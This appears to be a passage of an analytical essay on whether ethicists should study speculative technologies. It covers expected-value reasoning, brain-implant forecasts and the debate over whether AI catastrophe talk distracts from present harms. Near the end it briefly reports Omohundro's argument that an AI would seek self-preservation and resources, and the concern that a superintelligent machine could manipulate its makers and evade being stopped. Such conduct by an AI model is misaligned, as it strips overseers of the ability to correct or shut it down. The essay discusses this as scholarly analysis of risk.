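King and colleagues therefore add other children lost in other caves, some with a better chance of rescue. There aren't enough rescuers to search every cave at once. It then seems reasonable to start where success is most likely, or at least not to search the least promising cave while other children wait.

This is a fair correction, and it brings the case closer to the dispute about scarce attention. But each cave still holds one child, so the stakes are equal. Suppose one cave holds a single child with a 50 per cent chance of rescue, and another holds 100 children with a 2 per cent chance of saving them all. The expected number saved is half a child in the first cave and two children in the second. Some people would still choose the first, but its better odds no longer settle the matter. King and colleagues concede the general point that a highly improbable but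 highly valuable outcome can make moral demands on people.

### Which possibilities?

None of this shows which improbable scenarios ethicists should examine. King and colleagues trace this problem to the difference between "some" and "all" in Roache's main argument. If some future possibilities would be very good or very bad, it follows at most that some deserve attention, and a critic can accept that without anyone having to change what they work on.

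Nobody could examine every possibility to find the ones that deserve attention, but ethicists can sort them in stages, spending a few minutes on most and years on very few. They would still need a list to sort, and anyone can add to it. In the collider debate, Sandberg observed that people could spend an evening inventing disasters and add to the "known hazard" without learning anything.

Roache grants that many possibilities are so unlikely that considering them would waste time, and that when resources are limited, people should pursue more worthwhile projects instead. She disagrees with the critics about how to tell when a scenario is too speculative. She thinks that judgment should depend on how likely the scenario is, what is at stake, and how much anyone could do about it.

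### A comparison with invented numbers

An invented example shows how these factors interact. Problem A will kill 100 people, and work on it would save 50 of them. Problem B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 10 million people, or 1,000 expected deaths. The same amount of work on B would cut the risk by 1 per cent of its present size, saving an expected 10 people.

Someone choosing by probability would pick A, because its deaths are certain, while someone choosing by the stakes would pick B, which has both the worse worst case and more expected deaths. On these figures, A is the better choice because work on it would save more people in expectation, not because its deaths are certain. If work on B could cut its risk by more than 5 per cent, it would save more than 50 people in expectation, and B would become the better choice even though the disaster would still be very unlikely.

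The ranking also depends heavily on B's probability:

| Chance of B | Expected deaths from B | Expected lives saved by a 1% cut in risk | Cut needed to match A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.1 | Impossible |

Few people could say with confidence whether an unprecedented disaster had a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening. It is even harder to predict what an ethicist's work would achieve. An engineer may be able to estimate how far a safety valve reduces a risk, but nobody knows how far a journal article does. Work on present problems has the same difficulty, since a paper on deep-brain stimulation may help no patients. But people who work on a present, deadly problem can at least count the deaths and see later whether there are fewer.

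### Is speculation a red herring?

Roache concludes that speculation is a distraction. She argues that it matters most that ethicists, scientists and others focus on maximising what is most valuable, rather than that ethicists concentrate on current or likely issues. The example supports her in one respect, because there is no further reason to mark B down for being speculative once someone has taken account of the probability, the stakes and the effect of the work.

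A critic can accept this and still say that ethicists are wasting scarce attention. Nordmann could argue that deep-brain stimulation was the most valuable thing for them to study, and Roache's conclusion doesn't show that he would be wrong. She argues well that a topic isn't a waste of time merely because it is speculative. But whether the debates about immortality were a waste depends on what they achieved and what the same people would otherwise have done. Her conclusion therefore partly restates the problem of choosing what to study, though in better terms.

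It may also make sense to be more suspicious of a high estimate of expected value when the problem is speculative than when it is familiar. Estimates are usually least reliable where evidence is thinnest, so someone who searches many remote possibilities for the one with the highest expected value is likely to pick one whose value they have overestimated.

### Maximising and consequentialism

Talk of maximising value suggests consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, but Roache's advice may not depend on the whole theory. Someone who thinks it wrong to lie or kill for a good result can still try to do as much good as possible when choosing a research topic, since that choice rarely requires lying or killing. Value could also include fairness and respect for rights, although King and colleagues note that people would then have to balance several values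 against one another.

Even so, some people would object to maximising the good here. King and colleagues treat the distribution of ethical attention as a matter of justice, because famine, exploitation and health inequalities are harming people now. Rueda reports Hazem Zohny's observation that Google Scholar lists more publications on human enhancement than on "poverty ethics". Someone who believes that people already suffering have a special claim on others' help could object to this imbalance even if the work on enhancement did slightly more good overall.

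A similar problem arises with duties not to cause harm. In 2006 Weckert and Moor tried to resolve conflicts within the precautionary principle by using the idea that such duties are generally stronger than duties to do good. Clarke replies that they don't always take priority. It may be right to knock out a curious bystander with a rock if nothing else will stop him from accidentally setting off a bomb that would kill many people. But Clarke accepts that duties not to harm are generally more compelling, whereas a strict maximiser would give them no extra weight. *Three arguments against turning the Large Hadron Collider on* presents another difficulty for maximising. A gamble with a 50 per cent risk of destroying everything good would have positive expected value if the alternative outcome were slightly more than twice as good as the present one, yet hardly anyone would think it justified.

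Roache's cave case also fits awkwardly with her conclusion. People horrified at the thought of leaving the child probably think they owe the child a rescue, and they don't first ask what else the money could buy. If they are right, the case is better evidence for a duty of rescue than for maximising value.

### Present problems by default

King and colleagues take a position between Roache and the critics. They accept that improbable futures deserve some attention and call her advice to reflect on "our most important values" a good suggestion, but they still prefer to focus on current and imminent problems. They would weigh speculative problems against these using a realistic, scientifically rigorous assessment of the harms, the benefits and the chance that the problems will arise. They compare cryonics to searching a cave where success is highly unlikely when rescuers could probably save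 children elsewhere.

They don't say how strong the preference should be. If it only breaks ties, Roache could accept it, since she already allows that more worthwhile projects should come first. A stronger preference would favor A in the invented example even if work on B would save 60 people in expectation instead of 10. This could be reasonable, because in a real case the 60 would probably rest on guesses that nobody could check. If the figure were 500, the preference would be much harder to defend, unless the estimate was so poor that nobody should act on it.

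## What later advances in AI and brain-computer interfaces show

Some of the guesses in Nordmann's 2007 paper are easier to check now. He took examples from artificial intelligence and from brain-computer interfaces, which let people control machines with brain signals. Both fields have advanced a great deal since, although AI was only a side issue in the original dispute.

### AI in the original papers

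One of the if-and-then arguments Nordmann lists is that if machine intelligence leads to ever greater machine agency, people need to adjust their criminal codes to hold machines responsible. He attributes this proposal to the futurologist Ian Pearson and many others. He also attacks a 2006 essay in which Bostrom wrote that assuming AI was impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Bostrom thought that anyone who imagined 2050 without human-level AI was making "a big assumption", and that it was therefore important to consider that people might build intelligent machines within 50 years.

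Nordmann compares this to creationists who want schools to teach their doctrine because biologists can't offer absolute proof of evolution. He reads Bostrom as inferring from a lack of certainty that the outcomes are equally probable. This reading seems uncharitable, because someone can reject both assumptions and still think one outcome much likelier than the other. But Nordmann does identify a weakness, since the passage gives no evidence about how hard AI would be to build. The argument would look just as good with "molecular manufacturing" in place of "artificial intelligence", so it can't help anyone decide which of the two to prepare for.

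Roache cites the same essay, but her abstract names only nanotechnology and human enhancement, and King and colleagues mention no AI example in their account of her argument. Her reasoning extends easily to AI, which could turn out very well or very badly. But applying it to AI is an inference, and AI's progress doesn't show that she foresaw it.

As of late 2026, three decades of Bostrom's 50 years remain, but it would be hard to call the possibility incredible. Machines now do a lot of writing, programming and reasoning that only people could do in 2007. Politicians have taken the more alarming possibilities seriously for some time. According to the 2024 paper *Big bang, low bar*, the White House and Downing Street were discussing whether AI threatened humanity's existence even before the British government held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

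Machine agency has also grown, since people now give AI systems long tasks to carry out with little supervision. The "if" in this example has therefore largely come true, but it doesn't follow that criminal codes should hold the machines responsible. That "then" is still open to dispute, because legislators could hold the makers or users responsible instead. Ethicists could have compared these options in 2007 without knowing when such machines would arrive.

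### The forecast about brain-computer interfaces

Nordmann's most precise example comes from the draft minutes of a workshop on brain-computer interfaces. Paralysed patients using implanted electrodes to spell out words on a screen could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, four years later. According to the minutes, patients might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann complained that the writers neither endorsed nor questioned this extrapolation, and that Moore's Law made a mere "if" look like an assurance.

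The arithmetic supports his suspicion. Five letters a minute is about one word a minute, and people in natural conversation manage about 160, according to the 2025 review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. Matching them therefore required a 160-fold increase in speed. If the speed had kept rising twentyfold every four years, patients would have reached 160 words a minute by about 2013. If it had grown by the same number of bits each year, they would have reached only about four words a minute by 2020. The workshop's date instead fits a doubling roughly every two years, the usual statement of Moore's Law, though this may be a coincidence.

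The forecast failed. In 2023, Stanford Medicine reported that Pat Bennett, who had lost her speech to the paralysing disease ALS, could communicate through an implant at 62 words a minute. This was more than three times the previous record, so the record in 2020 cannot have been much above 20 words a minute. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a review from August 2026, gives error rates for Bennett's system and another from 2023. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent results for a man with ALS who read sentences from a screen, aloud or silently.

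| System | Words a minute | Words decoded wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Speller, 2006 | About 1 | Not given |
| Stanford, 2023 (125,000-word vocabulary) | 62 | 23.8% |
| Other system, 2023 (1,024-word vocabulary) | 78 | 25% |
| Card and colleagues, 2026, silent speech | 50 | 3.5% |
| Card and colleagues, 2026, speech aloud | 31 | Under 1% |

Progress since 2023 has been mainly in accuracy and convenience. The man in Card and colleagues' study used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researchers present. His carers needed about 20 minutes a day to set it up. He communicated almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute, rated 92 per cent of his sentences as at least mostly correct, and kept a full-time job. In November 2026, Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* reported that a woman with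 ALS could communicate silently at about 110 Mandarin characters a minute, with more than 90 per cent accuracy. One of her two implants reads the signals behind the tones that distinguish Mandarin words. Her speed doesn't belong in the table because Mandarin characters aren't equivalent to English words.

Nordmann was therefore right to distrust the date, since six years after it the fastest English system in the table runs at about half the speed of conversation. But the workshop's prediction that patients could expect enormous improvement was correct. The speed rose from one word a minute in 2006 to 62 in 2023, doubling about every three years. Someone who had prepared on the workshop's schedule would have been early, which is a much smaller mistake than preparing for a technology that never arrives.

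Nordmann's deeper objection was that no existing trend led from controlling a device by concentration to communicating thoughts as if by speech. Thoughts have meaning, and on some theories of language they exist among people rather than inside one person's brain, so he doubted that scientists had even begun to locate them. He was right that the old trend wouldn't continue by itself. Before 2020, patients moved cursors or clicked on letters, and the large gains came when researchers instead decoded activity from the brain areas that control the muscles of speech. But this method also avoided his philosophical difficulty, because an implant can turn an attempt to say a word into text without anyone knowing what a thought is or where it exists.

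### Privacy

Another of Nordmann's examples of an if-and-then argument is that a direct interface between brains and machines would threaten privacy, because machines could read minds. He acknowledged that Moor and Weckert had put this cautiously. They thought it might be difficult to read someone's thoughts but rather easy to detect signs of anger or sexual arousal.

The privacy problem that has arisen is narrower, because the recordings in Card and colleagues' study showed what the man was trying to say, including words he mouthed silently, rather than whatever he happened to be thinking. The speech decoder ran continuously in the background, though, and he could use the system for up to 19 hours without further help. He could turn on a "privacy mode" when he didn't want it to record him, and the researchers could not analyse those periods. People already have similar worries about medical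 records and microphones at home, which supports Shelley-Egan and De Jong's view that new technologies often make an old worry more pressing.

UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in 2025, which makes it harder to dismiss the early discussion of brain privacy as a distraction. But crediting that discussion with the recommendation would require showing that it influenced the drafters, or at least that they would have done worse without it.

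### Forecasts that have not come true

The other prospects in the dispute have made much less progress. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which campaigned for early preparation, argued that if molecular manufacturing was achievable within 20 to 50 years, people needed to prepare for global abundance and a new kind of economy. That range begins in 2027, and nobody has built the machines for molecular manufacturing. King and colleagues noted in 2011 that nanotechnology had advanced through other techniques, such as self-assembly, in which small components arrange themselves into larger structures. Nobody has ended ageing either. The *Guardian* columnist forecast lives of 110 years and the routine use of brain implants by 2036. So far, the implants help a small number of severely ill people.

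Sceptics have made bad forecasts too. King and colleagues recall that scientists once held that the adult brain could not replace its neurons and that nobody could clone a mammal. Nordmann predicted that brain implants for enhancement were technically and economically "doomed from the start". He argued that companies would perfect devices such as data gloves, which track hand movements, long before anyone could consider getting a useful implant. He still seems right about healthy people, who can already talk faster than any implant in the table, but a data glove cannot replace an implant for a paralysed person.

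A success rate calculated from these cases would be misleading. Nordmann chose them because he thought they illustrated bad reasoning, so they aren't a fair sample of what ethicists were discussing. Several of the deadlines are also decades away.

### Why a correct forecast is not enough

Suppose an ethicist in 2007 had predicted exactly how speech implants would work in 2026 and written a paper on their users' privacy. The paper would have been useful only if it had changed something for the better, perhaps by persuading engineers to add a privacy mode they would otherwise have left out. The engineers might well have thought of one anyway, because the need becomes obvious once a machine records a person at home all day. In that case, the ethicist would have been right about the future but could have spent the time better on deep-brain stimulation.

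Early work on a problem is more likely to matter if the problem takes a long time to solve or mistakes are hard to correct. AI may be such a problem. In 2008, the year of Roache's paper, Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, because it would need to do both to achieve its goal. Bostrom developed the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and people who study the dangers of AI still rely on it. So at least some early speculation about AI gave later researchers a problem to work on. That is better evidence that the speculation was useful than a correctly predicted date would be, although it doesn't show whether AI is any safer as a result.

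### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Nordmann's complaint about scarce attention has returned in the debate about AI. Many critics say that talk of a future catastrophe, such as human extinction, distracts people from the harm that AI is already doing. This worry predates ChatGPT, which made AI a popular subject in late 2022. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a set of interviews from that year, one expert remarked that vivid stories about superintelligent machines are very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make such machines the greatest risk.

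*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects the best-known versions of the objection that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from present harms. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors argued that doomsday talk encourages countries to race one another to develop AI, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens calls for regulation. They also argued that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The philosopher David Thorstad argued that companies use distant dangers to appear responsible, which reduces the pressure on them to deal with the harm they cause now. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted people to concentrate on known problems, such as misinformation, biased systems and the loss of privacy.

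These critics go further than Nordmann, who mainly accused ethicists of wasting their own time. They think some people benefit from the distraction, and that the victims of present harms have little say in what gets discussed. If they are right, replying that a catastrophe would be very bad isn't enough, because they can agree and still object to who sets the agenda.

### The survey experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this argument on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had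 ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much each would matter.

Participants worried more about AI's immediate harms than about a catastrophe. They thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms and thought these more likely, but rated the two about equal in impact. Reading about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It didn't lower their ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, and in the first experiment it raised them by 0.18 points.

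One result from the second experiment does suggest a distraction effect. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after correction for the large number of hypotheses, this fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). The third experiment, which was larger and asked each person about every outcome instead of one from each category, found no such drop. Its result deserves more weight, so a large distraction effect looks unlikely, at least just after people have read a few headlines.

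Some summaries of the findings go further. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concluded that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". It quoted Hoes's announcement of the paper, which stated as flatly as the paper's title that existential risks don't distract from immediate harms. In comments published by the University of Zurich, Hoes made the narrower claim that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

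The narrower claim is safer because the experiments measured concern, which is not the resource Nordmann called scarce. People can worry about both biased software and extinction, but a researcher can't spend the same hours on both, and a foundation with money for a single post has to choose between them, however worried the public is about each. Testing this version of the argument would require finding out how researchers, funders and legislators divided their time and money, and what they would have done if nobody had mentioned catastrophe. The experiments are also limited because five headlines can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage.

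Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to mobilise the public in support of AI regulation, so they tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that talk of extinction has not produced lasting engagement, and that concern rises more when people hear about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. If they are right, even someone who cares mostly about extinction has a practical reason to talk about present harms.

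### The distraction argument examined

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument in two steps. First, talk of catastrophe supposedly increases hype and investment, gives technology executives control of the policy debate, lets companies direct discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. Second, these effects supposedly distract people from real harms. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of catastrophe is the cause, and whether it would distract anyone.

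They conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported". Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, reaching $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Technology executives are prominent, but executives in many industries have dominated policy debates, and tobacco and energy companies did so by playing down risks. California's governor signed several laws against current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk. They also cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as talk of catastrophe increased. They accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might prioritize cleaning up training data, which might do little to prevent a catastrophe.

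One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The paper therefore doesn't come from a wholly neutral source, but its criticism of the causal claims is convincing. The evidence about growing interest is weaker, because interest in present harms might have grown even faster without the competition. The governor's veto is also ambiguous, because concern about catastrophe didn't prevail on that occasion but legislators had still spent time on the bill.

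The reconstruction also leaves out the simplest version of the argument, which needs no claims about executives or hype. Researchers have limited time, and an hour spent on present harms may do more good than an hour spent on a possible catastrophe. This is essentially Nordmann's objection, and Roache would ask whether the hour on present harms really does more good. For AI, that depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the research would reduce the risk, and experts disagree widely about both. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. That chance is far from negligible, but we can't infer from it whether another hour of research would help.

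Other critics accept that AI could be very dangerous but doubt that anyone needs to study scenarios in which it takes over. Swoboda and colleagues examine the argument that the danger depends on ordinary human failings, such as careless design and weak regulation, which people already have good reason to correct. They reply that people may have to study the scenarios to learn which failings matter most. This seems right for unfamiliar dangers, but much less so for familiar ones like poor security.

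Steven Pinker's solution to a malevolent, all-powerful computer is not to build one. Others point out that even a superintelligent machine would at first depend on people for electricity and chips, so people would have several chances to stop it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later chances would help much, since a machine far more intelligent than its makers might manipulate them or find resources elsewhere. They are more sympathetic to intervening before anyone builds such a machine. But people can only decline to build a dangerous machine if they can recognise it in advance, so even Pinker's advice requires someone to speculate about what it would be like.
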